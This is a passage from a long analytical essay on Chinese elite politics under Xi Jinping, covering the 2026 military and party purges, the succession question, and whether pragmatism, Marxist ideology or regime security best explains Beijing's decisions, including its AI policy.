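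The purges have hit the army hardest. Xi convened conferences on political work in the military in 2014 and 2024, and extensive purges of the high command followed both, according to Brookings' *Purges, personnel, and policy*. In September 2026 the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the official statement accused them of forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal to the party, and taking huge bribes to arrange promotions. The charge of forming cliques doesn't prove that a faction existed, since the party decides what counts as one and has not published its evidence.

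The scale of the purges became visible at the Central Committee's fifth plenum, or full meeting, held from 26 to 29 October. Only 279 of the 376 members named in 2022 attended (162 full members and 117 alternates). The Asia Society had counted 373 attendees in 2023 and 364 in 2024, according to The Tribune's *Party leaders fall from grace at fourth plenum*. The 315 who attended in 2025 were already the lowest share since the Cultural Revolution ended in 1976, the Egmont Institute found.

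The plenum confirmed 33 expulsions. Besides Zhang Youxia, the best-known names were Ma Xingrui and Liu Jianchao, a senior diplomat whom observers had seen as the likely next foreign minister. The party had expelled Ma in July, according to AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026). It expelled Zhang two months later, although he had come under investigation before Ma.

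IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) cites a count by The Diplomat that the party has removed 37 full members, 18 percent of the original total, and 15 alternates since 2022. After subtracting these removals from the 376, about 45 people had not been removed but did not attend. Illness or death may explain some of these absences. Nearly 20 of the absentees were full members, and only three of those were formally under investigation, so more expulsions may follow. The plenum filled 10 of the 24 seats it had emptied.

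Sixteen of the 33 were military officers. Only two of the seven seats on the commission that commands the armed forces still have active occupants, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, according to Loo. *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, also described Zhang as the commission's only member besides Xi. The plenum did not fill the empty seats.

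Many of the others came from technology and industry:

- Ma Xingrui had run the state space contractor before he governed Guangdong and led the party in Xinjiang.
- Jin Zhuanglong had been minister of industry and information technology.
- Lei Fanpei had chaired state space and shipbuilding companies, Yuan Jie a missile maker, and Yu Jianfeng the national nuclear corporation.
- Zhao Xiaozhe had been deputy head of the military's own science and technology commission, according to 愛傳媒's *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026).

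The Epoch Times, a newspaper linked to the banned Falun Gong movement and hostile to the party, counted seven senior figures from the arms industry among the 33 (黃, 2026, *中共五中全會爆9大異常！33高官遭除黨籍創新高 軍委人事、習接班問題引關注*). The names on the official list support at least the general pattern. The party also punished two heads of financial regulators. It expelled Yi Huiman, who had overseen the stock market, but took away only the party posts of Li Yunze, who had supervised the banks.

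These cases could mean that Xi was breaking up an arms-industry faction, or equally that investigators were tracing bribes. Executives who sell missiles and officers who buy them have many chances to exchange bribes, and one arrest would lead to the next even if those involved had never formed a political group.

The purge has shown little sign so far of disrupting AI policy. Beijing had already replaced Jin as industry minister in 2025, and his old ministry was still co-signing AI documents in May 2026. Cai, Ding and Zhang Guoqing, the senior politicians with the clearest responsibilities for AI, remain in office. The purge could affect military AI more, because the army has lost senior commanders, a science official and several of its main suppliers at about the same time.

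### Faster orders, fewer warnings

Concentrated power lets the leadership change direction quickly. Under Hu, a dispute between two agencies with different patrons on the Standing Committee could last for years. Xi can settle such a dispute by deciding it himself or by letting officials know what he prefers. After ChatGPT appeared, for example, the planning agency moved quickly into AI policy. If an AI system caused a disaster, a leader with this much authority could presumably shut it down across the country sooner than a committee of equals.

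Xi is also harder to correct than Hu was. A member of Hu's Standing Committee could object to a policy and count on some protection from colleagues or retired patrons, whereas most of today's members built their careers on Xi's approval. The party's personnel department also manages the careers of about 3,000 senior officials in the party, government, state companies and universities, according to the Asia Society Policy Institute's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). These officials know that a quarrel with the centre could end their careers.

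China's worst example of a leader punishing bad news dates from 1959. Local officials had been exaggerating harvests to please Mao, who was trying to industrialise the country rapidly in the Great Leap Forward. Mao could have changed course when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned him that the policy was failing. Instead, he dismissed Peng and launched a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts. Officials kept inflating their reports, the state kept collecting grain based on them, and tens of millions of people starved before Mao eventually changed course.

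Some of the same incentives exist now, though nothing on that scale is happening. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that officials are punished both for making mistakes and for doing too little. They respond by documenting everything, chasing rankings and reporting the numbers their superiors want. The party punishes this empty formalism too, so officials produce even more paperwork to show that they are fighting it. Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society also told Loo that innovation requires trying things that may fail, but a single failure can now ruin an official.

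AI policy creates many opportunities for this behaviour. If Liaoning's AI industry were falling short of its growth target, for example, officials there could meet it by relabelling ordinary software and machinery firms as AI companies, and leaders in Beijing would conclude that AI Plus was succeeding. A hospital that had bought a flawed diagnostic system under the same programme might keep quiet about the errors. In both of these hypothetical cases, a pragmatic leader would see no reason to change a failing policy.

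Xi's defenders see the purges differently. Zhang Fuhai, a senior discipline official, said after the plenum that the leadership had removed "serious hidden dangers" from the party, the state and the military, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). The party is praising itself, but the argument has some merit. If generals were selling promotions, the army was putting the wrong people in command, and no leader could have trusted what they told him. Local officials have also long ignored orders from Beijing. Anthony Saich told Loo that Xi controls the centre but remains frustrated with officials who pretend to comply or do nothing. Analysts cited in the report that ABC News carried say the campaign now also covers officials who perform badly, which would make it partly a way to improve performance.

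The softening of the generative AI rules in 2023 also gives some support to the view that Xi leaves the details to others. One-man rule still left room for argument at lower levels, at least on a technical subject on which the leadership had not taken a position. But objecting to a clause is much safer than objecting to a goal Xi has announced, and the worst mistakes may be in the goals themselves.

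The party is trying to get better information by having its discipline inspectors report to the centre more often. Inspectors can catch a governor who invents figures, but they are less likely to report that a governor was right to doubt a policy. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told NPR that local officials may respond to the extra scrutiny by avoiding risks and experimenting less, the opposite of what Xi intends. The purges have probably made officials more obedient and less forthcoming, though outsiders cannot measure either effect and Xi may have private sources of information.

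### The succession

Xi will be 74 when the next party congress meets in the second half of 2027. A full fourth term would keep him in charge until 2032, and China may have to make its most important decisions about advanced AI during that term.

Xi has no known successor. The October plenum promoted no apparent candidate, and few experts expect him to choose one at the congress, according to Joseph Torigian, a specialist on Chinese elite politics, who spoke to NPR. IANS reported that The Diplomat had identified some younger officials who may be rising, including Liu Jie, the governor of Zhejiang, and Zhu Zhongming, the mayor of Shanghai. Both would normally need years in higher posts before they could lead the party.

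Xi has reasons to delay naming a successor. An heir attracts officials who are planning for the future, and so becomes a rival to the leader who chose him. Mao and Deng each turned against two of their intended successors. But delay is also risky, because the party has no deputy general secretary who would take over automatically. If Xi died or fell seriously ill, the rest of the Standing Committee would have to agree on a replacement. They might do so quickly, since they all have an interest in keeping the party united, or they might split along lines that outsiders hadn't known about. They would be choosing with the military commission nearly empty and the customs that once governed successions no longer in force.

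## The view that the leadership is pragmatic

Xi's power would be less worrying if he and his colleagues reliably dropped policies that failed. Many observers think China's leaders have mostly done this since Mao died. In their view, the leaders kept the Marxist vocabulary but stopped basing policy on Marxism, and now judge policies mainly by whether they make China richer and stronger.

### Judging policy by results

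The party makes much the same claim about itself. Hua Guofeng, who succeeded Mao, promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed, a position known as the "Two Whatevers". In May 1978 a newspaper article argued that practice was the only test of truth, which implied that Mao could have been wrong. The national debate that followed helped end Hua's leadership, according to Our China Story's *11 May 1978*.

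That December, Deng (1978) told senior officials that a party that did everything by the book would perish. He wanted ministries to try new management methods in one region or trade before spreading them. He also wanted to judge party committees in economic units mainly by innovation, productivity, profits and incomes, where failure is easy to see. Beijing Review (2008), a state magazine, traces this approach to the early 1960s, when Deng argued for any measure that helped production. People call this his "cat theory", after his remark that a cat's colour doesn't matter as long as it catches mice.

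The party's later record supports much of the claim. In the late 1970s officials in Anhui province let farm families work their own plots. Harvests rose, and the leadership extended the practice to the whole country and dissolved Mao's communes. It also let Shenzhen experiment with foreign investment and markets, and copied much of what worked there. These changes contradicted what the party had taught for decades. Deng (1988) explained them in *We Must Continue To Emancipate Our Minds and Accelerate the Reform* as a lesson from failure, saying that the Cultural Revolution and the errors that began in 1957 had wasted twenty years.

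Local trials became a routine part of government. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 official documents to identify 633 trials that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. About 54 percent led to national policies. Carbon trading, for example, started in five cities and two provinces in 2011 and went national in 2021. A reform of county finances reached 1,246 counties over more than a decade, but the leadership never extended it nationwide. Dogmatic leaders would have little reason to run so many trials or to let nearly half of them lapse.

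But the same study shows that the leadership learns less from these trials than it could. In about four-fifths of them, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. Local governments spent almost 5 percent more on the relevant policy area during a trial, but didn't keep this up when the policy went national. Trials were also more likely to lead to national policies if the test sites received a windfall from land sales, which had nothing to do with whether the policy worked. China's leaders seem to want to know what works, but they often judge the trials too favorably.

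New trials peaked at 76 in 2013, Xi's first full year in power, and had fallen by nearly half by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute at least part of the fall to ministries taking direct control of their local offices, which made trials harder to arrange. The share of trials that became national policy hardly changed. The fall therefore may not mean that Xi is less interested in evidence than his predecessors were.

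### Careerists and true believers

Another argument for the pragmatic view is that few party members are ideologues. Althaus and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that most members are "probably careerists" and guess that 5 to 25 percent, or 5 to 25 million people, are true believers. They say that "pragmatic technocracy" replaced Mao's fanaticism long ago, but that the party still enforces ideological conformity. They also note that they are not experts on China.

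There is good evidence that careers matter to people who join the party. *Who Wants to Be a Communist?* (Dickson, 2013) draws on a 2010 survey of 3,874 city residents and finds that newer members were much more likely than older ones to acknowledge career motives. Anyone who wants a senior post in government or a state company more or less has to join. University recruiters hold special classes to weed out careerists, but these deter few applicants. Dickson later told the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss that people who joined after 1989 did so mostly for career benefits, whereas those who joined under Mao were more likely to cite ideology. Urban households with a party member are also 21 to 24 percent wealthier than similar households without one, according to *How Much Does Party Membership Pay?*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI.

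Still, members may be no more careerist than other people. About 75 percent of students in a 2009–2013 Beijing survey had applied to join the Party, according to Sixth Tone's *Party People*. The researchers counted students as pragmatic if they skipped compulsory classes outside their major more often than classes within it. These students were less likely to apply than those who never skipped class. The measure is crude, since it may mostly reflect diligence. But *Seeking out the Party* (Xie and Zhang 2017) also describes applicants as less career-minded than other students, more obedient and less independent-minded.

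Obedience matters more than careerism here, because a party full of careerists would not necessarily have pragmatic leaders. Ambitious members will praise a policy their superiors like, whether it succeeds or fails. In 1978, Deng complained of officials who adjusted their words and actions to "whichever way the wind is blowing", and treated this as a symptom of rigid thinking.

The estimate of 5 to 25 percent is also very uncertain. The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China*, a review of Chinese surveys, agrees that few people deeply believe the official ideology, but makes a partial exception for officials. In a survey of 1,300 officials in Anhui, almost 80 percent chose Marxism as their belief system. Many presumably gave the safe answer, though nobody knows how many. Yet 60 percent of the same group agreed, at least to some extent, that corruption and problems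 such as housing and medical care were more threatening than ideological challenges. Some officials may well be both sincere Marxists and practical administrators.

### What belief in feng shui can show

Althaus and colleagues support their view of party members with one statistic, that 40 percent of members believe in feng shui, the traditional practice of arranging buildings and objects to bring harmony and good luck. They consider this belief hardly consistent with Marxist materialism, which rejects the supernatural. The figure appears in Pew Research Center's *Chinese Communist Party promotes atheism*, an article that draws on *Measuring Religion in China* (2023).

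Pew's data came from the 2018 China Family Panel Studies, because China does not let foreign organisations run surveys there. A Chinese university surveyed almost 34,000 adults in 25 provinces, who answered yes or no to the question "Do you believe in fengshui?" Among people outside the party, 48 percent said yes, so members were only somewhat more sceptical.

The question used *xiangxin*, a fairly weak Chinese word for belief that can mean little more than trusting something. Someone who moves a desk just in case and someone who pays an expert to choose a grave site could both have answered yes. Saying yes also carried little risk, since the authorities tolerate feng shui as a harmless superstition.

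The figure does show that many members have not fully accepted the party's official view of the world. So does Pew's finding that only 44 percent of party members called themselves atheists in another survey from 2018, even though the party requires all of them to be atheists. But belief in feng shui is little evidence of why people joined. A village party secretary could sincerely believe in socialism and still want her front door to face south. Nor does it show that members are pragmatic, since people can be as dogmatic about feng shui as about Marx.

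The figure also does not produce the estimate of true believers. If believing in feng shui ruled out being a true believer, 60 percent of members could still be one, far more than the estimate's upper bound of 25 percent. Like other surveys of members, this one provides almost no information about the party elite.

### Engineers and administrators

Some people expect China's leaders to be pragmatic because of their training. In 1978 Deng called for promoting specialists and told the Central Committee to take the lead in studying modern economics. From the 1980s the party officially looked for people who were revolutionary, young, educated and professional, but in practice it played down the first requirement, according to Dickson. By 2002 all nine members of the Standing Committee had technical degrees, mostly in engineering.

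The current committee is more mixed in background. Xi studied chemical engineering, Li Qiang studied agricultural machinery, and Ding Xuexiang worked for years at a materials research institute, while most of the others studied the humanities or social sciences. Those who see the leadership as pragmatic argue that engineers learn early that a badly designed bridge will fall whatever its designer believes, and that officials who have run a province have had to solve practical problems.

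There is little historical evidence that technical training prevents dogmatism. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, and several of his senior colleagues had trained as engineers, yet they kept central planning while the economy stagnated. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamist extremists, although hardly any engineers become extremists. These examples show that engineers can be dogmatic, but they don't show that engineering is the cause.

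The one-child policy is a closer test of whether the leadership is pragmatic. Around 1980 Song Jian, a missile scientist, used computer projections of population growth to argue for a strict limit on births. Historians dispute how much he influenced the decision. The leadership kept the limit until 2016, more than twenty years after the birth rate had fallen below the level needed to replace the population. Technical methods can make the case for a policy look more certain than it is, which makes the policy harder to question.

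Administrative experience seems more relevant than a degree, because governors see policies succeed and fail. But they also learn to impress their superiors. Wang and Yang found that the officials with the strongest promotion incentives were particularly likely to put extra money into policy trials. A better test of the argument would compare officials with different backgrounds who inherited the same failing policy, and see who changed it sooner. Without that comparison, leaders' biographies are weak evidence that they are pragmatic.

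### Objections and replies

Critics of the pragmatic view often cite zero-COVID, the policy of stopping every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns. The leadership kept it for most of 2022, after the Omicron variant had made outbreaks much harder to contain, and confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for weeks. Defenders reply that the policy had saved many lives, that too few elderly people were fully vaccinated for a safe reopening, and that the leadership dropped it that December. This reply is only partly convincing, because leaders waiting for a safer moment should have made vaccinating the elderly their priority, but officials put enormous effort into testing instead.

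The campaign against technology companies that began in late 2020 raises a similar objection. It reduced the companies' market value by more than a trillion dollars and discouraged private investment. Defenders reply that some of the companies had abused their market power or encouraged risky lending, and that the leadership eased off when the economy weakened. Large losses alone don't prove dogmatism, since a pragmatist may accept them for an important enough goal. It would be stronger evidence of dogmatism if leaders had persisted after learning that the campaign was damaging their own goals.

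A deeper objection is that leaders can be flexible about means but rigid about ends. In March 1979, three months after calling for open minds, Deng told a forum of party theorists to keep seeking truth from facts, but in the same speech he laid down four principles that could not be debated, including the party's leadership and the socialist road. Althaus and colleagues point out that even fanatical regimes have allowed "islands" of practical thinking in fields that bring power, which is how Stalin's Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. China developed its own atomic and hydrogen bombs during the twenty years that Deng called wasted. Success in AI would therefore be poor evidence that the leadership is pragmatic about anything else.

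People who hold the pragmatic view can accept all this, because their claim is mainly about means. But leaders with fixed goals have little reason to correct harms that don't interfere with those goals. If an AI surveillance system led to the arrest of innocent people but made protests rarer, a leader who cared only about order might consider it a success.

### What the view predicts for AI

A pragmatic leadership would base its AI policy on results and set doctrine aside when it made Chinese AI less capable. It would test new uses of AI in a few places and expand the ones that worked. It would support private companies if they built better models than state institutes, and relax content rules that left Chinese models clearly behind foreign ones. The softening of the generative AI rules in 2023 fits this prediction.

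Only doctrines with practical drawbacks can test the prediction. If a company can train its chatbot to praise core socialist values without making it worse at mathematics or programming, both pragmatic and dogmatic leaders would keep the requirement. The view would be hard to defend if the leadership kept a doctrinal rule for years after its own officials had reported that it was holding back Chinese AI.

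Even pragmatic leaders could misjudge AI. If officials tested an AI tutor in the best schools of Hangzhou, a rich city with many software engineers, good results there would be weak evidence of how it would work in a poor county. Trials also lasted 2.25 years on average in Wang and Yang's data, and an AI system could be obsolete by then. Trial and error works best when mistakes are small and reversible, as they were when a few Anhui villages divided up their land, but some mistakes with advanced AI might be large and irreversible.

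## The view that ideology guides Xi's decisions

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, agrees that Deng and his two successors governed pragmatically, but he thinks Xi ended that era. In *The World According to Xi Jinping* (2022), he wrote that under Xi "ideology drives policy more often than the other way around", and called Xi a true believer. He made the case at length in *On Xi Jinping* (2024), which is based on his Oxford doctorate. If Rudd is right, Xi's speeches on Marxism are a guide to what Xi will do about AI.

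### Rudd's three shifts

Rudd calls Xi's ideology "Marxist nationalism" and says it has moved China in three directions. He uses "left" in roughly the sense it usually has in Chinese politics, which is more party control and state ownership.

Rudd argues that Xi moved politics to the "Leninist left", towards a disciplined party under one leader. In a leaked 2013 speech on propaganda, Xi warned that the disintegration of a regime often starts with ideas, and that once ideological defences fall, other defences are hard to hold. Rudd links this fear to the purges, the tighter control of the army and police, and a 2019 campaign to re-educate party members in theory.

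Economic policy moved to the "Marxist left" more slowly. The market reforms that the party promised in 2013 had stalled by 2015. In 2017 Xi announced that the party's central task was to correct "unbalanced and inadequate development". The state then bought stakes in private companies, and party committees gained more say over their managers. In late 2020 Xi set out a programme of "common prosperity", under which the rich were expected to give money "voluntarily" to causes the state favoured. Rudd also thinks Xi lost confidence in markets after the global financial crisis of 2008 and the Chinese stock market crash of 2015. That loss of confidence seems to have come more from experience than from ideology, even if Xi drew the wrong conclusion.

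Foreign policy moved to the "nationalist right". In 2013, according to Rudd, the party dropped Deng's advice to hide China's strength and bide its time. China went on to build and garrison islands in the South China Sea, rehearse a blockade of Taiwan and use trade to punish countries that offended it. Rudd traces the confidence behind these actions to Xi's belief that capitalism is in decline and that history favours China.

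### What Xi tells the party

Much of the evidence for Rudd's view comes from what Xi says to other officials. In December 2012, weeks after taking office, he told party insiders in Guangdong that the Soviet Union had collapsed partly because its communists' convictions had wavered, and that nobody had been man enough to resist. The journalist Gao Yu revealed the remarks in an essay that China Change translated as *Beijing Observation* (2013). *Vows of Change in China Belie Private Warning* (Buckley, 2013) reports that three insiders confirmed them.

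Xi repeated the point in a 2018 speech to senior officials, which Sine quotes in *Learning from the Soviet Collapse*. He said the Soviet party had 200,000 members when it took power, 2 million when it defeated Hitler and nearly 20 million when it lost power, but by then its faith had disappeared. The leaked and official versions agree, so this was not a passing remark. But both times Xi was urging subordinates to be loyal, which he would have done whether or not he believed his account of the Soviet collapse.

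His explanation leaves out much, including the stagnant Soviet economy. A 2006 party documentary emphasized corruption and a privileged class among the causes of the collapse. Its 2022 successor, made for party officials, mentioned neither and blamed disloyal leaders and Western influence. Sine suspects the leadership had changed what it wanted junior officials to hear, but not necessarily what it believed.

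Xi gave his fullest early statement of belief in a January 2013 speech to the new Central Committee, officially translated as *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2024). He said that communism was still the party's ultimate goal and that capitalism was doomed. He added that colleagues who thought communism unattainable lacked faith in historical materialism, Marx's theory that changes in production drive history. But he also told officials to treat practice as the sole test of truth. He expected Western countries to lead in science, technology and military power for a long time, and quoted Deng's estimate that building socialism could take dozens of generations.

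Xi was therefore open to evidence about methods but not about the final outcome. He treated doubt as a fault in the doubter, and nobody alive today would live to see a prediction about dozens of generations fail. This fits the definition of dogmatism used here. Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), which covers a longer Chinese text of the speech, notes that Xi used a religious vocabulary of faith, devotion and sacrifice, and that he asserted his Marxist claims without arguing for them.

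Three months later the party's General Office sent officials a secret communiqué, now known as Document No. 9. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained a copy, which ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) translated. It warned against people who promoted any of seven things:

- constitutional democracy, with separate powers and competing parties
- "universal values", such as Western ideas of human rights
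- civil society independent of the party
- neoliberalism, meaning full privatisation and free markets
- journalism free of party control
- "historical nihilism", meaning criticism of the party's past
- doubts about market reform, or about whether China is still socialist

The communiqué ordered officials to deny such ideas any outlet and to keep people who agreed with the party centre in charge of the media. A harsh crackdown on human rights lawyers, journalists and academics followed. ChinaFile's editors were confident that the text was genuine but unsure whether it reflected the views of the whole leadership or one faction, although according to the text, the central leadership had approved it.

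The last item on the list applies to critics on both sides. A Marxist who complained that China had turned capitalist broke the same rule as a liberal who wanted faster reform. This suggests the party cared less about following Marx than about deciding for itself what Marxism means.

The plenum of October 2026 used similar language. In its communiqué, published by Xinhua, it praised the ideal of communism and credited the party with two answers to the old problem of every Chinese dynasty rising and then decaying. Mao gave the first in 1945, when he said that the people would oversee the government. Xi added the second, "self-reform", meaning that the party finds and corrects its own faults. The plenum called these discoveries unique in the history of Marxist parties. Self-reform owes more to Lenin than to Marx, because it makes the party its own judge and gives no role to independent courts,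 newspapers or rival parties.

### Marx or Lenin

Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung of SOAS University of London also take Xi's ideas seriously but reach a different conclusion. In *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (Tsang and Cheung, 2024), they argue that Xi Jinping Thought is mostly about protecting the regime and its leader. They say it takes its methods of organisation and discipline from Lenin but reflects no real commitment to socialist ideals. According to Brødsgaard's review, *Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, The Political Thought of Xi Jinping*, they read all of Xi's available speeches since 2012 and used software to find the words he repeats most. They also compared the speeches with the party's plans and with what officials then did.

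Rudd accepts that power matters to Xi but denies that it is Xi's main purpose. He thinks Xi sincerely analyses the world through dialectical materialism, the theory that change comes from the clash of opposing forces. In a roundtable by Lampton, Brown and colleagues (2024), Tsang and Cheung replied to their reviewers that Xi's hold on power matters more to him than even national rejuvenation.

Common prosperity is good evidence for those who doubt that Marxism guides Xi's decisions. They point out that Xi has given the party enough control to carry out socialist policies, yet the state has poured money into new technologies and left the welfare system largely unreformed. Xi has also warned against "welfarism" that supports lazy people. Blanchette (2024), in *Is Xi Jinping a Marxist?*, a review of both books, adds that the government jails labour activists and student Marxists, and that common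 prosperity had faded to the margins of policy by 2024.

Rudd's defenders can reply that Lenin also jailed socialists who disagreed with him, so the arrests don't prove that Xi has abandoned Marxism. They can also argue that Marx expected a society to become highly productive before it could share goods according to need, so a sincere Marxist might put factories and laboratories ahead of pensions. This second reply is coherent, but it makes welfare policy useless as evidence of whether Xi is a Marxist, because generous and meagre welfare would both count as Marxist.

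Some critics also question whether these ideas are Xi's own, because Wang Huning of the Standing Committee drafts much of what appears in Xi's name. Tsang and Cheung answer that Xi approves every text, and that Wang has prospered under three very different leaders by guessing what each wanted. The speeches are therefore good evidence of what Xi wants officials to think, even if someone else wrote them.

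Kerry Brown, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, doubts that private belief matters much. Around 2008 he asked the director of a Marxism department in Harbin whether he believed in Marxism-Leninism. The director froze and never finished his answer. Brown argues that leaders' careers depend on the official ideas whether or not they believe them. That is probably true of everyday politics, but sincerity would matter if the doctrine became inconvenient, because a cynic would find a way around it sooner than a believer would.

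### From Marx to a policy on AI

The doctrine on technology uses some of Marx's terms. A society's productive forces are its workers, tools, materials and know-how. Its relations of production are the arrangements for owning the tools and materials and organising the work. In a 2018 speech for Marx's 200th birthday, published in English as *Study and Practice Marxism* (2025), Xi called productive forces the most dynamic and revolutionary factor in social progress. Marxists hold that when these forces change, the rest of society must eventually change too, and they explain the replacement of feudalism by capitalism this way.

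Xi introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" on a tour of Heilongjiang province in 2023, according to Qiushi's *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024). He explained it to the Politburo in January 2024, in a talk published as *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (2024). The phrase means advanced production that relies on innovation instead of ever more labour and investment. One of his measures of success, total factor productivity, comes from mainstream economics. But he justified the policy with the Marxist claim that productive forces are "the final cause of all social and political changes". He also complained that China still depended on others for core technologies. In January 2026 he told the Politburo that developing future industries would help foster these forces, according to the official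 summary.

Someone who believed all this might reason about AI as follows:

1. Production drives history, and AI could change production more than any technology since the steam engine. The countries that lead in AI will shape the next stage of history.
2. Socialism will win in the end, but capitalist countries still have the more advanced productive forces. China must overtake them to prove that its system is better and to achieve national rejuvenation.
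3. Capitalist countries will try to stop this, so China needs its own chips, software and supply chains.
4. The relations of production must suit the new forces. The party should therefore reform research funding, education and the market for data. It can also use private companies, because China is still in the primary stage of socialism.
5. Ideas affect the economy in return, and the Soviet party fell when it lost control of them. Chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people must not spread the ideas that Document No. 9 condemns.
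6. The party understands where history is going, so it must direct the whole process.

The resulting policy would be to invest heavily in AI, spread it through industry, reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and control what chatbots say. But a Chinese nationalist who wasn't a Marxist could arrive at almost the same policy, wanting domestic chips because of rivalry with the United States alone and censoring chatbots simply for fear of dissent.

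Marxism might make more difference to how a leader interprets other countries' actions. Rudd gives the example of Mao, who in the 1950s thought the logic of history made an American attack on China inevitable. No attack came, and Rudd thinks the belief may have delayed better relations by a decade. If Xi reasoned the same way, he might dismiss a sincere American proposal to limit dangerous AI as an attempt to hold China back. He might also respond to a failed chip programme by spending more on it, confident that history would eventually prove him right.

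The theory also has an implication that the party avoids. *Xi Jinping and the Unsettling Logic of Marxist History*, published in India's World, points out that, for Marx, new productive forces eventually come into conflict with the existing political order. A consistent Marxist would have to ask whether AI might make one-party rule obsolete, much as industry helped make feudal rule obsolete. In his 2024 talk, Xi wanted institutions to adapt to new technology, but the ones he named were markets, research, education and the management of talent. He used the theory to support investment but did not apply it to the party itself.

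### Cause or justification

A leader can choose a policy because of a doctrine, or choose the policy first and find a doctrine to justify it. Doctrine is more likely to be the cause if it predated the policy, ruled out an attractive alternative and required the leader to give up something he valued. It should also explain why he acted differently from predecessors who faced similar problems.

Rudd stresses that changes in Xi's doctrine signalled his foreign policy well in advance, but timing alone is little evidence that the doctrine caused the policy. A leader has to prepare officials for a new policy whatever his reasons for it. Similarly, a company may announce a merger before completing it, and the announcement helps outsiders predict the merger but doesn't cause it.

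The phrase "new quality productive forces" did not cause China's push into advanced manufacturing and AI, which began before Xi used it. The government launched Made in China 2025, a plan to produce robots, aerospace equipment and other advanced goods at home, around 2015. The State Council issued its AI plan in 2017, six years before Xi used the phrase. The phrase may have helped officials to explain and expand these policies.

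The older idea that productive forces drive history did come first, but it can justify almost any policy that promises growth. *Reflections on 习近平 坚持历史唯物主义不断开辟当代中国马克思主义发展新境界* (Backer, 2020) translates, with commentary, a talk on historical materialism that Xi gave the Politburo in December 2013. Xi used the theory to support giving the market a decisive role, a policy the Central Committee had adopted only weeks earlier. Rudd describes Xi's later turn towards the state as Marxist too. If the same theory can support both policies, something else must explain why Xi moved from one to the other.

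Leaders can also use doctrine against their opponents. About a year after that talk, Xi held a Politburo session on dialectical materialism. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China president stresses Marxist materialism in effort to silence critics* thought he was using the session to quiet opponents on both the left and the right.

The timing fits better for the doctrine on ideological control, since Xi's warnings about the Soviet collapse and Document No. 9 both came before much of the crackdown. But a leader who cared only about staying in power would have cracked down too. Xi's predecessors also held similar beliefs, yet they gave scholars and journalists more freedom than Xi does. In 1989 Deng accused the West of waging a world war "without gunsmoke" against socialist countries, and Sine shows that Jiang and Hu both blamed the Soviet collapse on the betrayal of socialism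 or Marxism. Defenders of the view that ideology guides Xi can reply that he holds the belief more firmly, or that he has the power to act on it.

The best evidence that doctrine shapes Xi's decisions comes from economic policy. Xi redefined the party's main task in 2017, and common prosperity and the campaign against technology companies followed about three years later, at great cost to private business. In 2022 Rudd predicted that Xi's Marxism would slow growth, and that he would try to muddle through with as few ideological changes as possible. Xi kept the Marxist language, but common prosperity faded and the pressure on technology companies eased once the economy weakened, so he gave up at least part of the programme. This is consistent with Rudd's theory, because he describes Xi as combining ideological purity with "technocratic pragmatism", but the theory becomes less useful for prediction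 as it allows for more pragmatism.

Some historical evidence supports Rudd's view. Blanchette, though sceptical of Xi's Marxism, notes that Russian and Chinese archives, when they were open, showed that Cold War leaders based key decisions on ideology as well as on power. Observers who had dismissed their Marxist language as a performance were mistaken. The equivalent records for Xi are closed, and he too may believe more of what he says than his critics assume.

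The evidence so far suggests that ideology influences what Xi fears more than which economic policies he chooses. His view of the Soviet collapse has been consistent in private and in public, and it fits how he has governed the party. But he has adjusted his Marxist economics whenever growth or control required it.

Advanced AI could produce a clearer test of whether ideology guides Xi's decisions. If it allowed companies to replace tens of millions of workers without causing unrest, a nationalist leader would welcome the extra output, and a leader concerned only with power would have little reason to interfere. A Marxist ought to object that a few owners were collecting the income, and ought to change who owned the machines even if that slowed China down.

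## The view that keeping power comes first

Other scholars think that China's leaders want above all to stay in control, and will give up both good results and Marxist principles to do so. On this view, unlike the pragmatic one, the leaders will knowingly reject a policy that would make China richer or healthier if it would also leave the party with less control.

Victor Shih, who directs a China research centre at UC San Diego, made this case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. He said the top leaders generally respect experts, and he believes, from talking to people who have lectured to the Politburo, that the questions afterwards are unscripted. But he thinks the leaders will reject good advice if it would weaken their control over, for example, banks or scientists, even when the party's survival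 isn't at risk. During the pandemic, according to a paper he co-wrote, experts told the leadership that the American mRNA vaccines were better than Chinese ones. The leadership still allowed only domestic vaccines in China, to help the country's drug makers.

Leaders overruled experts in the vaccine decision, but it isn't clear that they did so to keep power. An economic nationalist might also have protected an industry that Beijing wanted to build up. If helping a drug company counts as protecting the party's power, almost any policy does, and the view can't be proven wrong. Better evidence would come from cases in which leaders sacrificed another goal to keep control.

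### Promoting the weak

Promotion may be such a case, because leaders sometimes pass over capable people. *Coalitions of the Weak*, a UC San Diego article about Shih's work, traces his interest in the subject to a puzzle in his data on the Chinese elite. The Cultural Revolution had brought down thousands of officials and generals, but one group of generals had kept their posts.

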